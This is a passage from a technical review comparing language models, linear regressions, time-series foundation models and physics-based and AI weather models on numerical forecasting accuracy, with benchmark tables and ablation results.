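Cao and Wang also tested the models on an artificial signal, cos(2πt) + cos(2t), with different amounts of noise. The models received 400 points and had to forecast the next 100. The signal's two cycles never line up the same way twice, so a model cannot forecast it by copying an earlier stretch. Ocean tides, which combine lunar and solar cycles, are a natural example.

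| Standard deviation of the noise | MSE of LLMTime (GPT-3.5) | MSE of ARIMA |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.78 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.78 | 0.04 |
| 0.2 | 1.13 | 0.17 |
| 0.3 | 1.41 | 1.18 |
| 0.4 | 2.00 | 0.59 |

The signal has a variance of about 1, so a forecast of zero at every step would have an MSE of about 1 without noise and 1.04 with noise of 0.2. LLMTime was only a little better than this zero forecast on the clean signal, and worse once the noise reached 0.2. ARIMA had the lowest MSE in all five rows, though its uneven scores suggest that chance played a part in individual rows.

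These results do not quite contradict those of Gruver and colleagues, who also used the eight Darts series but tested different language models. LLMTime's clearest advantages in 2023 were on probabilistic scores, while Cao and Wang measured only the error of point forecasts.

### Linear models fitted to the same history

Park and colleagues compared language models with a linear regression that forecasts each value as a weighted sum of earlier values, which is simpler than most ARIMA models. Earlier work had shown that such regressions can beat the neural networks to which Gruver and colleagues compared LLMTime. Park and colleagues' new step was to fit the regressions only to the history included in the language model's prompt.

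On the Weather dataset, that history was 384 ten-minute steps, or 64 hours, and the task was to forecast the next 32 hours. The researchers cut the history into overlapping pieces of 192 steps and fitted the regression to predict the second half of each piece from the first. They tested two versions, DLinear-S and RLinear-S. The table gives the MAE on normalised values for Weather, ETTm2 (measurements from an electricity transformer) and daily exchange rates.

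| Forecaster | ETTm2 | Exchange rates | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.232 | 0.360 | 0.188 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.246 | 0.465 | 0.166 |
| ARIMA | 0.340 | 0.346 | 0.310 |
| N-BEATS (neural network) | 0.280 | 0.381 | 0.217 |
| DLinear-S | 0.204 | 0.230 | 0.164 |
| RLinear-S | 0.182 | 0.257 | 0.139 |

Both linear models had lower errors than both language models on all three datasets, and lower MSE as well. GPT-4o beat ARIMA on two of the three, so how good it looks depends on which statistical baseline it is compared with. The table doesn't include persistence, which would have been an especially informative baseline for exchange rates.

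Like Gruver and colleagues, Park and colleagues scored only the last window of each test set in their main comparison, so the number of independent cases is small. The Weather scores, for example, come from 21 variables measured at one station during the same 32 hours. GPT-4o's MAE on ETTm2 also varied from 0.232 to 0.526 depending on the sampling temperature, which controls how random the answers are. GPT-4o lost even at the best of these settings, which is the one shown in the table.

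The linear models had an advantage because they learned a single set of weights from all 21 Weather variables together, which gave them 4,053 pieces to learn from. The language models received one variable at a time.

Park and colleagues reduced both concerns with a further test, in which they moved the forecast window through the entire test period and scored one target variable per dataset. GPT-4o had an MAE of 0.339 on ETTm2, 0.329 on exchange rates and 0.035 on Weather, compared with 0.139, 0.273 and 0.024 for the best linear model. The linear models also had lower MSE on every dataset, so an unlucky final window does not explain the main result.

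The very small Weather errors in this test may be misleading. If the target was the customary last column, carbon dioxide, the missing-data codes described earlier would have shrunk every normalised error. GPT-4o's MSE of 0.0024 would then be only slightly better than the roughly 0.003 of a flat-line forecast, and the model would have been forecasting a gas concentration rather than the weather.

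### Sensitivity to noise

Park and colleagues noticed that LLMTime's best results came from clean data. GPT-4's forecasts were almost perfect when it continued smooth mathematical functions, but adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, made its errors much larger. For a station whose temperatures span 7 °C, this noise would be 0.007 °C, less than an ordinary thermometer can detect.

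They then altered eight real series in three ways. "Gaussian" noise adds random errors, "constant" noise shifts values by a fixed amount, and "missing" noise replaces values with a fixed number, often zero. The table gives the mean absolute error (MAE).

| Forecaster | Clean | Gaussian | Constant | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.825 | 0.922 | 0.902 | 0.990 |
| GPT-4 | 0.696 | 0.733 | 0.785 | 0.912 |
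| Llama 2 70B | 0.720 | 0.778 | 0.877 | 0.840 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.701 | 0.887 | 0.818 | 0.846 |
| DLinear-S | 0.707 | 0.706 | 0.712 | 0.711 |
| RLinear-S | 0.718 | 0.720 | 0.717 | 0.744 |

On the clean series, GPT-4 was about as accurate as the linear models, with a slightly lower MAE and a slightly higher MSE. Its MAE rose by 5% with Gaussian noise and by 31% with "missing" values, while DLinear-S's MAE hardly changed.

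The "missing" column measures how well the models handle false readings rather than gaps, because nothing in the prompt marks a zero in a series of passenger numbers as false. LLMTime can mark a real gap by writing "NaN" (not a number) in its place. Gruver and colleagues found that LLaMA-2 70B forecast well despite gaps marked this way, with a CRPS competitive with those of methods that filled the gaps by interpolation. For weather-station data, this suggests removing faulty readings before writing the prompt.

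Park and colleagues conjecture that tokenisation causes the sensitivity to noise, but say that the mechanism needs further study. Temperatures of 19.9 and 20.0 °C are nearly equal but have no digit in common, so a tiny error can change every token. Splitting numbers into single digits is evidently not enough to solve the problem, since the Llama 2 tokeniser does that and the errors of Llama 2 70B still rose.

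The preference for simple rules could also be responsible. A model that relies on an exact rule may fail to find it when the numbers are slightly off, whereas a regression averages out the noise over many pieces of the series. Memorisation is another possibility, since the eight series appear to be the well-known ones from Darts, and noise would make a memorised series harder to recognise.

### Attempted remedies

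Park and colleagues tried several ways to make GPT-4o more accurate:

- **More history.** Doubling the input from 384 to 768 values raised the MAE on all three datasets, for example from 0.188 to 0.208 on Weather. On artificial signals, longer inputs helped language models slightly and the linear model a great deal.
- **Smoothing the input.** A Gaussian filter, which averages neighbouring values, lowered GPT-4o's MAE on Weather to 0.170 and on ETTm2 to 0.200, but raised it on exchange rates. It made Llama 3.1 70B worse on Weather. Smoothing also flattens sudden peaks, which would be a serious drawback for rainfall.
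- **Other prompts.** Asking the model to reason step by step gave an MAE of 0.195 on Weather, and showing it worked examples gave 0.192, both slightly worse than LLMTime. With 768 values, step-by-step reasoning reached 0.183.

None of these reduced the Weather error to the best linear model's 0.139. *Enhancing Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasting in Off-the-Shelf LLMs via Noise Injection* (2025) proposes adding noise instead of smoothing.

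### Models from 2025 and 2026

Language models have improved greatly since GPT-4o, and their numerical forecasts have improved too, but by less. *STRIDE* (Ahamed, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for several newer models on ten datasets covering energy, sales, computing, transport and share prices. The datasets come from the same group's benchmark, *TFRBench* (Ahamed, Parmar and colleagues, 2026), which also grades the models' written reasoning, so the prompts probably contained more than bare numbers. The scores below are average MASE values for two groups of five datasets.

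| Forecaster | First five datasets | Other five datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.26 | 1.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.46 | 1.20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.85 | 1.41 |
| ARIMA | 0.94 | 1.79 |
| Chronos-2 (time-series foundation model) | 0.77 | 0.78 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was clearly better than its predecessor and beat ARIMA on both averages. ARIMA had a lower MASE than Gemini on six of the ten datasets, but very poor forecasts of hourly road traffic and taxi rides worsened its averages. Chronos-2 had lower averages than any of the language models.

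Xu and colleagues concluded in an August 2026 survey that the evidence did not establish that language models extrapolate numbers more accurately than specialised models. A test published two months later is consistent with this. In *GIFT-Eval-CTX*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 a list of past values and the number of steps to forecast, without naming the quantity. They did not use LLMTime's rescaling or digit spacing. The baseline was a seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the last full cycle, such as yesterday's hourly values. The table shows each forecaster's MASE divided by the baseline's, so values below 1 are better than the baseline.

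| Forecaster | 30–60 steps | 480–600 steps | 720–900 steps | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.851 | 1.071 | 1.049 | 0.953 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.967 | 1.325 | 1.206 | 1.109 |
| Moirai-2 (foundation model) | 0.740 | 0.798 | 0.852 | 0.782 |
| TimesFM-3 (foundation model) | 0.750 | 0.795 | 0.823 | 0.780 |

At short horizons, GPT-5.6 Sol's error was 15% lower than the baseline's, and the two foundation models' errors were about 25% lower. At longer horizons, both language models were less accurate than a forecast that repeats the last cycle.

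The models failed at longer horizons partly because they often returned the wrong number of values. At these horizons, GPT-5.6 Sol returned the requested number only about 40% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.8 about 2%, even though the prompt repeated the instruction. Liu and colleagues cut surplus values and padded short answers. At short horizons almost every answer had the right length, so those scores are better evidence of forecasting ability.

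The choice of test cases probably made the foundation models look worse than they are. Liu and colleagues wanted difficult cases, so they kept a window only if leading foundation models had all forecast it badly, with an average error of at least 10% of the range of the future values. The foundation models still did better, but because of this selection, the scores do not show how any of these models would do on ordinary windows.

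Only 666 of the 10,000 windows come from weather and river-flow datasets, and the overall scores combine them with data on road traffic, electricity use and computer servers. The test also scores a single number per step, so it does not measure forecast distributions, on which LLMTime did best in 2023. The two models could not run code or call a forecasting program in this part of the test. *WhatIf-Bench* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro other measurements alongside the history, so it tests the use of added information, which a later section covers.

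## Language models built into forecasting networks, and models trained only on series

Researchers also build language models into larger networks that convert measurements into vectors, run these through the language model's layers and convert the result back into numbers. The language model itself reads and writes no digits. Unlike LLMTime, such a network needs training on time series. Building one also requires access to the language model's internal layers, so the studies use open models such as GPT-2 and LLaMA. Researchers disagree about whether the language model makes these networks more accurate.

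### From patches to forecasts

Inside a language model, each token becomes a vector (a long list of numbers), and the later layers process only vectors. A network can therefore skip the text and supply vectors of its own. If the invented station had 512 past daily highs, the usual steps would be:

1. Subtract the mean of the 512 values and divide by their standard deviation.
2. Cut the series into patches, for example 16 patches of 32 days.
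3. Use a small trained layer to turn each patch into a vector of the length the language model expects.
4. Pass the vectors through the pretrained language model. Most or all of its weights are frozen, which means that training does not change them.
5. Use a trained output layer to turn the result into all the forecast values at once, and undo the scaling from step 1.

The network always returns the requested number of values, which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 often failed to do. But it usually outputs a single value per step, without the forecast distributions that were LLMTime's main strength.

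One Fits All (2023), also known as GPT4TS, follows these steps closely. Its language model is GPT-2, and training changes only the parts that encode position and rescale the signals between layers. According to *PowerPM* (2024), a paper on models for power systems, the version with six GPT-2 layers has about 105 million parameters, 24 million of them trainable.

*Time-LLM* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) adds two steps. The first rebuilds each patch from "text prototypes", a small set of vectors that the network learns as combinations of the language model's word vectors. It computes Z = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where Q comes from the patches, K and V come from the prototypes, and d is the number of dimensions in the vectors being compared. Each patch becomes a weighted average of word-like vectors, and this average might stand for something like "short up then down steadily". The second step puts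 a written prompt before the patches. The prompt describes the dataset and the task, and gives the input's minimum, maximum, median, trend and most important time lags.

Time-LLM normally uses LLaMA-7B with all its weights frozen. *PowerPM* lists Time-LLM at 7.28 billion parameters in total, of which 58.6 million are trainable, more than in all of GraphCast, an AI weather model. Jin and colleagues reported that Time-LLM outperformed specialised forecasting models, and credited the language model's pattern recognition and reasoning.

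CALF (2024) has two branches based on GPT-2 and treats each variable's whole history as one token. The first branch is frozen and uses word vectors, much as Time-LLM does. The second has small trainable additions and produces the forecast. Extra terms in the training objective keep the two branches similar.

All three methods train layers before and after the language model. Those layers might produce good forecasts by themselves, so a low error does not show that the language model helped.

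### Removing the language model

Tan, Merrill and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?*, tested this with ablations, which are experiments that take out one part of a system and measure the effect. They made three changes to each method:

- **Removal.** The encoded series goes straight to the output layer.
- **Attention.** A single attention layer, trained from random weights, takes the language model's place.
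- **Transformer.** A single transformer block, also trained from random weights, takes its place.

They used the eight datasets on which such methods are usually tested: four from electricity transformers, plus weather, road traffic, electricity use and influenza-like illness. They added five more, on exchange rates, Covid deaths, taxi rides, cash withdrawals and the US economy. They measured MAE and MSE on all 13 datasets, giving 26 comparisons per method. At least one ablation beat Time-LLM in each of the 26, CALF in 22 and One Fits All in 19.

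These counts somewhat overstate the case because three ablations compete with one original. If all four versions were equally good, an ablation would come first in about 19 or 20 of the 26 comparisons by chance. The result for One Fits All suggests that the language model made no difference, while Time-LLM did clearly worse than chance. Removing the language model without replacing it lowered the error in 16 comparisons and raised it in 9 for Time-LLM, 18 and 7 for CALF, and 13 and 11 for One Fits All. The rest were ties.

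The Weather dataset was one of the language models' better ones. The table shows the MAE on normalised values.

| Method | With language model | Removal | Attention | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-LLM | 0.270 | 0.272 | 0.254 | 0.254 |
| CALF | 0.273 | 0.277 | 0.279 | 0.277 |
| One Fits All | 0.254 | 0.272 | 0.256 | 0.256 |

All three methods did slightly better with the language model than with nothing in its place. But the best score, 0.254, was also within reach of a single attention layer. (The paper describes Weather as data from 1,600 US locations, but the number of variables and time steps it lists match the Jena station.)

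The perfect score against Time-LLM, 26 out of 26, depends on Tan and colleagues' own rerun of the method. On the eight standard datasets, the rerun produced higher errors than the published ones in 15 of 16 cases. Against the published errors, the best ablation wins only 5 of 16 comparisons, with 2 ties. The rerun is still the fairer comparison because all versions ran under similar conditions.

The difference in computing time is much larger than any difference in accuracy. Training Time-LLM to forecast 96 steps of the Weather data took 3,003 minutes, or about 50 hours, while its ablated versions took about two minutes each. One Fits All took 152 minutes and its ablated versions 16 to 24, while CALF took 12 minutes and its ablated versions about 2. Producing a forecast took about 28 times as long with Time-LLM as with its ablated versions, 2.3 times as long with One Fits All and 1.2 times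 as long with CALF.

Three further tests looked for benefits that the average errors might hide:

- **Pretraining.** Tan and colleagues compared four versions of CALF on eight datasets. GPT-2 with random weights, trained from scratch on the series, had the lowest error in 8 of 16 comparisons. Pretrained GPT-2 was best in 5 when left frozen and in 3 when fine-tuned. Random weights left frozen never won, but on Weather even that version's MAE was only 1.4% above the best. The surrounding layers evidently do nearly all the work.
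- **Shuffled input.** A model that makes special use of order should suffer more than others when the order is destroyed. Shuffling the whole input raised Time-LLM's error by 52% on one transformer dataset, and its ablations' errors by 50% to 56%. On the illness data, however, the figures were 99% for Time-LLM and 73% to 77% for its ablations. Tan and colleagues conclude that language models have no special ability here, but the illness result fits that conclusion poorly. It comes from a short series of 966 weekly values.
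- **Little data.** With 10% of the training data, Time-LLM was better than its version without a language model in 7 comparisons and worse in 6, with 1 tie. Its clearest gains were on the two hourly transformer datasets, where its MSE was 9% to 11% lower. CALF did better without its language model in 12 of 14 comparisons.

Tan and colleagues then built a small network with only patches and one attention layer, and it performed about as well as the methods that use language models. They suggest using language models for tasks that involve text and reasoning, and do not claim that the models are useless for time series.

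### A larger test with the opposite conclusion

Qiu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of LLMs in Time Series Forecasting*, argue that earlier tests were too narrow because they mostly used a separate network for each dataset, whereas a pretrained language model should be most useful for transferring knowledge between datasets. So they trained one network on 55 datasets at once, then tested it on later parts of 10 of these and on 7 datasets not used in training. The whole collection has more than 8 billion observations.

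Two designs were tried, both using all the layers of GPT-2. One keeps GPT-2 frozen and rebuilds the patches from word vectors, as Time-LLM does. The other fine-tunes GPT-2 on the series. Both designs include a written prompt that gives the dataset's name and the minimum, maximum and median of the input.

In the frozen design, the version with pretrained GPT-2 had lower error than both the version without GPT-2 and the version with random weights on 6 of the 10 familiar datasets and 6 of the 7 new ones. In the fine-tuned design, it had the lowest error on 7 of the 10 familiar datasets and 5 of the 7 new ones. The table shows the MSE for some of the datasets.

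| Dataset | Frozen GPT-2 | Frozen design, GPT-2 removed | Fine-tuned GPT-2 | Same network, trained from random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 0.225 | 0.240 | 0.226 | 0.242 |
| Transformer (ETTm1) | 0.353 | 0.328 | 0.354 | 0.340 |
| Road traffic | 0.401 | 0.377 | 0.418 | 0.406 |
| Wind (new) | 1.015 | 1.447 | 0.963 | 1.324 |
| Solar power (new) | 0.228 | 0.287 | 0.274 | 0.297 |
| Beijing air quality (new) | 0.612 | 0.638 | 0.688 | 0.706 |
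| Plant sap flow, ZafNoo (new) | 0.547 | 0.512 | 0.583 | 0.574 |
| Nasdaq shares (new) | 0.735 | 1.854 | 0.749 | 0.793 |

The last two columns are the best evidence that pretraining on text helps, because they compare the same network with and without it. Pretraining lowered the error on Weather by 7% and on Wind by 27%. But an MSE near 1 on Wind is still poor, since always forecasting the average would do about as well.

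Qiu and colleagues found that the language model helped most where the distribution of values shifts strongly over time. In another experiment, a trained switch let each patch pass through frozen GPT-2 or skip it. Between 14% and 21% of patches passed through on the four familiar datasets where forecasts had been more accurate without the language model, compared with 62% on Weather and 84% on Beijing air quality. Larger language models did not help consistently, and replacing the 2019 model GPT-2 with Qwen-3 models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters slightly raised the frozen design's average error.

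### How far the two studies conflict

The two studies' main findings are compatible because the networks were trained differently. Tan and colleagues trained a separate network for each dataset and found no reliable benefit from the language model. Qiu and colleagues ran their ablations only on networks trained on many datasets, and found the largest benefits on datasets left out of training. Even in Qiu and colleagues' results, removing GPT-2 from the frozen design lowered the error on 4 of the 10 datasets used in training.

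Their statement that the results "overturn prior negative assessments" is too strong, because they did not repeat the ablations under the earlier conditions. They also left out the small trained replacements, which were often the strongest alternatives in the earlier study. On Weather, their frozen GPT-2 network, trained on 55 datasets, has an MSE of 0.225, compared with 0.224 for the single attention layer that Tan and colleagues put into Time-LLM and trained on Weather alone. The two studies' set-ups differ in some details, but these scores are not evidence that a user with one well-recorded station needs the language model.

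Averaged over the seven new datasets, the frozen design's MSE was 0.524 with GPT-2 and 0.761 without it, but two datasets, Wind and Nasdaq, account for 94% of that difference. On the other five, the average was 0.383 with GPT-2 and 0.405 without it, a reduction of 5%. Qiu and colleagues used a single random seed, so a difference this small could partly be chance.

Much of the benefit came from the prompt. Removing the prompt but keeping GPT-2 raised the average MSE from 0.524 to 0.673 on new datasets and from 0.471 to 0.488 on familiar ones, close to the 0.493 of the network without GPT-2. The prompt contains useful text, such as the kind of measurement and its frequency, but also the input's minimum, maximum and median, which the scaling in step 1 removes. A small network could take in those three numbers directly, and giving them to the version without GPT-2 would show how much the language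 itself contributes.

### Models trained only on series

Time-series foundation models also transfer what they learned from many datasets to new series, but without a language model. Qiu and colleagues compared their frozen design with three of them, Chronos, UniTS and Moirai, on the seven new datasets. Its MSE was lower than that of Chronos and UniTS on all seven datasets and lower than Moirai's on five. The Chronos and Moirai versions date from 2024, and newer ones exist. The GPT-2 network had also been trained on 55 collections of series, so the comparison is not between a model trained only on text and models trained only on series.

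GIFT-Eval, a public benchmark, compares foundation models with older methods on 97 forecasting tasks from fields such as energy, transport and nature. Its score is the weighted quantile loss, which approximates the CRPS and measures how well a set of forecast quantiles fits the outcome. Chen and Wang divided each model's loss by that of a seasonal naive forecast and took the geometric mean over the tasks. The table shows their results from files accessed on 14 July 2026.

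| Forecaster | Loss relative to seasonal naive |
|---|---|
| Seasonal naive | 1.000 |
| Auto-ARIMA | 0.912 |
| DeepAR (trained network) | 0.853 |
| DLinear (trained linear model) | 0.846 |
| N-BEATS (trained network) | 0.816 |
| Moirai-2.0 | 0.516 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 0.490 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.485 |

Chronos-2's loss is 47% lower than Auto-ARIMA's, and all three foundation models perform far better than the networks trained for each dataset. No study has found such a clear advantage from adding a language model. The developers report no leakage of test data, but Chen and Wang point out that nobody has independently audited the complete training data.

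*LiveHouse-TS* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by scoring forecasts of values that did not yet exist when the models made them. The benchmark collects 17 continuously updated datasets, including temperature, air quality, river flow, water level and wave height. The first results cover 1 June to 1 July 2026 and compare eight foundation models and four classical methods on the 10 datasets with no gaps in collection. The table lists some of these methods with their average rank among all twelve, where 1 is best.

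| Forecaster | RMSE rank | CRPS rank |
|---|---|---|
| Moirai-2.0 | 4.70 | 2.30 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 3.30 | 9.20 |
| Chronos-2 | 3.80 | 7.25 |
| Toto-1.0 | 10.70 | 2.95 |
| ARIMA | 7.45 | 8.70 |
| Exponential smoothing | 8.00 | 9.45 |
| Seasonal naive | 9.00 | 10.00 |

Most foundation models ranked above all the classical methods, so their advantage does not depend on leaked test data. The exceptions were Toto-1.0, which ranked last of all twelve on RMSE, and TimesFM-2.5, which ranked below ARIMA on CRPS despite having the best RMSE rank. Wen and colleagues attribute TimesFM-2.5's CRPS rank to poorly calibrated ranges. It might also come from how the benchmark converts each model's output into quantiles, since TimesFM-2.5 does well on GIFT-Eval's quantile score.

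Moirai-2.0 had the best overall CRPS rank and was among the top two in most fields, but did poorly on weather, air quality and ocean data. An average over many fields is therefore a weak guide to how a model will forecast physical measurements. The benchmark's example forecasts show some typical errors:

- **Wave height.** Forecasts from Chronos-2, TimesFM-2.5 and TiRex, another foundation model, started with some variation and then faded towards a flat line, losing the cycle in the data.
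- **Fine-particle pollution.** Four models forecast the later rise but underestimated the sharp increase at the start. ARIMA stayed near past levels throughout.
- **Flow of the Potomac River.** The flow dropped quickly just after the forecasts began, and every model in the example reacted too slowly and forecast too much water.

These are single examples, and average ranks do not show how large the errors were. One month is also a short test. In four weekly rankings, for weeks 27 to 30, Chronos-2, TiRex, TimesFM-2.5 and TabPFN-TS each ranked first on CRPS at some point, and Moirai-2.0 never did. The results give much stronger evidence for the advantage of foundation models as a group than for any order among them. The benchmark does not include climatology or a weather service's forecasts, so it cannot show whether any of the models would be useful to a meteorologist.

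### Failures on simple signals

Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations without Fundamentals*, looked for weaknesses that don't show up in averages. They generated artificial series from 28 simple processes, such as straight lines, sine waves, exponential growth and random walks. Chronos-2, Moirai and Toto forecast 48 values from the preceding 208.

Chronos-2 was the best of the three models. It continued straight lines almost perfectly but flattened exponential growth, where the actual series changed 1.9 times as much from step to step as its forecast did. On trends and cycles, all three tended to forecast values too close to the historical average. A forecaster with this bias would tend to underestimate a rapidly rising river.

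The researchers also gave the models a second series, an exact copy of the first that ran 48 steps ahead, so the input already contained the correct forecast. On random walks, this lowered Chronos-2's error only from 1.02 to 0.98 times that of persistence, although copying the second series would have lowered it to zero.

Further training could correct each weakness separately. Training Chronos-2 on exponential series improved several measures on those series by more than 50%, and training it on random series with leading copies lowered its error relative to persistence by 24%. But when Ghoroghchian and colleagues trained it on all 28 processes together, the median improvement was only 1% to 5%. They suspect that the architecture limits the model, though they say longer training or another training method might help.

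Leading signals are common in nature. An upstream gauge shows a flood wave before it reaches a town, and a station to the west often records a cold front first. To test a real case, the researchers used hourly flow at two places on the Delaware River, about 100 miles apart. Changes in flow take roughly 14 hours to travel downstream from one to the other. The researchers compared 14-hour-ahead forecasts from Chronos-2 with those from DLinear, a linear model that had 840 parameters in this test and trains in a few minutes on an ordinary processor.

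Without the upstream gauge, Chronos-2 was clearly better, with a MASE of 7.16 against DLinear's 8.82. Adding the gauge lowered DLinear's MASE by 24%, to 6.69, and Chronos-2's by 6%, to 6.74. DLinear, a tiny model, therefore gained far more from the upstream data. But the final scores are almost equal and come from one river, so they are not evidence that linear models forecast rivers better. Fitting a regression to upstream data takes little computation, so where such data are available, a test of any larger model should include one for comparison.

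## What physics-based and specialised AI weather models achieve

In the Delaware River test, forecasts improved when the models received data from one upstream gauge. Weather models similarly use data from around the globe, because tomorrow's weather at a station depends on today's weather elsewhere. Their forecasts are freely available for almost any place, so they are the natural standard for judging a language model's weather forecasts.

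### How a physics-based forecast works

The first step is data assimilation, which merges new observations with a short-range forecast made a few hours earlier. Both contain errors, and the more accurate one gets more weight. Suppose the short-range forecast for the invented station is 22 °C, with a typical error of 1 °C. The thermometer there reads 24 °C, with a typical error of 2 °C, mainly because one thermometer does not represent a whole grid cell. The reading's weight is 1²/(1² + 2²) = 0.2, and the combined estimate is 22.4 °C.

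ECMWF does this for the whole atmosphere at once with a method called 4D-Var. In simplified form, it searches for the initial state x that minimises

J(x) = (x − b)ᵀB⁻¹(x − b) + Σ [y(t) − h(x, t)]ᵀR⁻¹[y(t) − h(x, t)].

Here b is the short-range forecast, y(t) are the observations made at time t, and h(x, t) is what the instruments would have read at that time if the atmosphere had started from x and followed the model's equations. R contains the expected errors of the observations. B contains the expected errors of the forecast and describes how errors at different places are related, so a reading at one station also corrects the estimate for the surrounding area. Meteorologists call the resulting initial state an analysis.

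The model then divides the atmosphere into grid cells, about 9 km wide in ECMWF's IFS. For each cell it calculates how pressure differences accelerate the wind and how the wind carries heat and moisture in from neighbouring cells. It updates all the values, moves forward a few minutes and repeats the calculation. If a cold front 800 km west of the station moves east at 40 km/h, it reaches the station after 20 hours of simulated time.

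A model with 9 km cells can't directly simulate smaller processes such as individual thunderclouds, turbulence near the ground and evaporation from leaves. Formulas called parametrisations estimate the average effect of these processes from the values in each cell. Meteorologists tune some of the constants in these formulas to observations, so even a physics-based model is partly empirical. *Medium-range forecast skill of 2m temperature in the IFS and AIFS* (Haiden, 2026) reports that retuning one constant, which controls evaporation from tall vegetation, substantially improved ECMWF's temperature forecasts in tests.

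To get probabilities, ECMWF runs the model many times from slightly different initial states and randomly varies the parametrisations. If 15 of 50 runs have more than 10 mm of rain at the station on Thursday, the raw forecast probability is 30%.

Finally, a statistical correction adapts the output to the station. For the 200 m height difference mentioned earlier, it adds 1.3 °C, because temperature usually falls by about 6.5 °C per kilometre. A regression of past readings on past forecasts can remove other regular errors, such as night forecasts that are always too warm for a frosty valley.

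Improving the initial state and the treatment of the ground helps most at short lead times. ECMWF upgraded both in November 2024. 4D-Var now uses temperature and humidity readings from ground stations day and night; of these, it had previously used only daytime humidity. According to *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* (Haiden, Janousek and colleagues, 2025), the whole upgrade lowered the CRPS of northern winter temperature forecasts by 11% one day ahead and by 2% ten days ahead.

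### What AI weather models replace and what they keep

AI weather models use a neural network in place of both the equations and the parametrisations, but most still depend on a physics-based system for their initial state and training data. The ensemble version of AIFS, for example, starts its 50 perturbed runs from the same initial states as the physics-based ensemble.

This dependence became a problem in 2026, when ECMWF introduced a new version of the IFS with a more accurate analysis. ECMWF (2026) found that AIFS forecasts became significantly worse when started from the new analysis, and recovered only after the model was trained further on analyses of that kind. The network had evidently adapted to quirks of the old analyses. A physics-based model's forecasts can also get worse when its input changes, but its equations don't have to be learned again.

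Google's WeatherNext 3, released in September 2026, is partly independent of the analysis. It takes in two ECMWF analyses six hours apart and the 12 most recent hourly satellite images (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026, *WeatherNext 3*). The latest available analysis is always 6 to 12 hours old, but the images are only about an hour old, so the model can issue a useful new forecast every hour. Rasp and colleagues also trained it on readings from thousands of weather stations, and it can forecast temperature for a specific place and altitude, not just for a grid cell.

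AI-DOP, the ECMWF system that forecasts directly from observations, builds its own initial state by processing the last 30 hours of observations in five six-hour windows. Since 2025, ECMWF has developed a prototype that runs daily on observations as they arrive, with their gaps and delays.

### GraphCast and GenCast

GraphCast showed in 2022 and 2023 that a neural network could compete with the best physics-based model. It outperformed HRES, the IFS's single high-resolution forecast, in over 90% of the tested combinations of variable, height and lead time. GraphCast produces a single forecast, without a range of possible outcomes. Its successor GenCast, published in 2024, produces an ensemble and outperformed ECMWF's physics-based ensemble in over 96% of cases, according to Google. These percentages count every win, however small. Neither model leads the rankings any more, though studies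 of AI weather models still often test GraphCast.

### Accuracy in degrees and days

In 2025, the IFS's forecasts of near-surface temperature five days ahead had an RMSE of 2.74 °C in the US Midwest and 4.74 °C in Siberia, according to Haiden. Actual temperatures typically differed from normal by 5.89 °C and 7.07 °C respectively, which is roughly the RMSE of using climatology as the forecast. The IFS's error was therefore about 53% smaller than climatology's in the Midwest and 33% smaller in Siberia.

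Simple methods that use only the station's past temperatures would do much worse at this lead time. If departures from normal in the Midwest faded as quickly as at the invented station, the RMSE on day 5 would be 5.7 °C for damped persistence and 7.3 °C for persistence. A language model given only the past temperatures would have to extract much more information from them than damped persistence does to get near 2.74 °C.

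These IFS errors are measured against ECMWF's own analysis. Errors against thermometer readings are usually larger, because thermometers also record local effects that a grid cell averages out. Haiden found the largest errors against station readings at high latitudes, far from the sea and in mountains. The cause of the errors also changes with lead time. Ten days ahead in the Midwest, errors in the temperature about 1.5 km up account for almost 60% of the variation in errors near the ground, so the errors come mostly from forecasting the wrong weather pattern. In Siberia at short lead times, they account for almost none of it, which suggests that local processes near the ground are the cause.

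AIFS is now more accurate than the IFS on most measures. Haiden and Chevallier's *Forecast performance 2025* reports that its errors are typically 5% to 15% smaller for forecasts from a few days to two weeks ahead. The table combines their results with Haiden's.

| What ECMWF compared | AIFS relative to the IFS |
|---|---|
| Temperature near the ground | 10–15% better |
| Temperature about 1.5 km up, day 5 | RMSE 10% lower |
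| Number of very large temperature errors, day 5, winter | Typically 10–20% lower outside the tropics |
| Rain | About 10% better |
| Position of tropical cyclones | Much smaller errors |
| Strength of tropical cyclones | Larger errors, usually too weak |
| Temperature in mountainous areas, day 5, winter | Larger errors |

If the temperature gain applied evenly to the Midwest, it would lower the day-5 error from 2.74 °C to about 2.4 °C. IFS temperature forecasts have improved by only about 1% a year on average, so this gain equals a decade or more of earlier progress. For rain, AIFS gains half a day to a full day of lead time, so its six-day forecast is about as good as an IFS forecast for five to five and a half days ahead.

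The physics-based IFS still has advantages over AIFS. AIFS works on a 31 km grid, and ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* calls the 9 km IFS indispensable for detailed maps and for linking the atmosphere to other parts of the Earth system. ECMWF's *Known AIFS Single forecasting issues* lists smoothness first. The single-forecast version of AIFS was trained to minimise squared error, which rewards blurring, so some of its lead in RMSE may come from smoothness. The ensemble version was trained on a form of the CRPS, which does not reward blurring in the same way, and it also beats its physics-based counterpart, with CRPS values for temperature up to 15% lower.

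The German weather service produces better ensemble forecasts of temperature than ECMWF's IFS up to four days ahead, mostly because the German service continually adjusts its parametrisations in response to recent errors.

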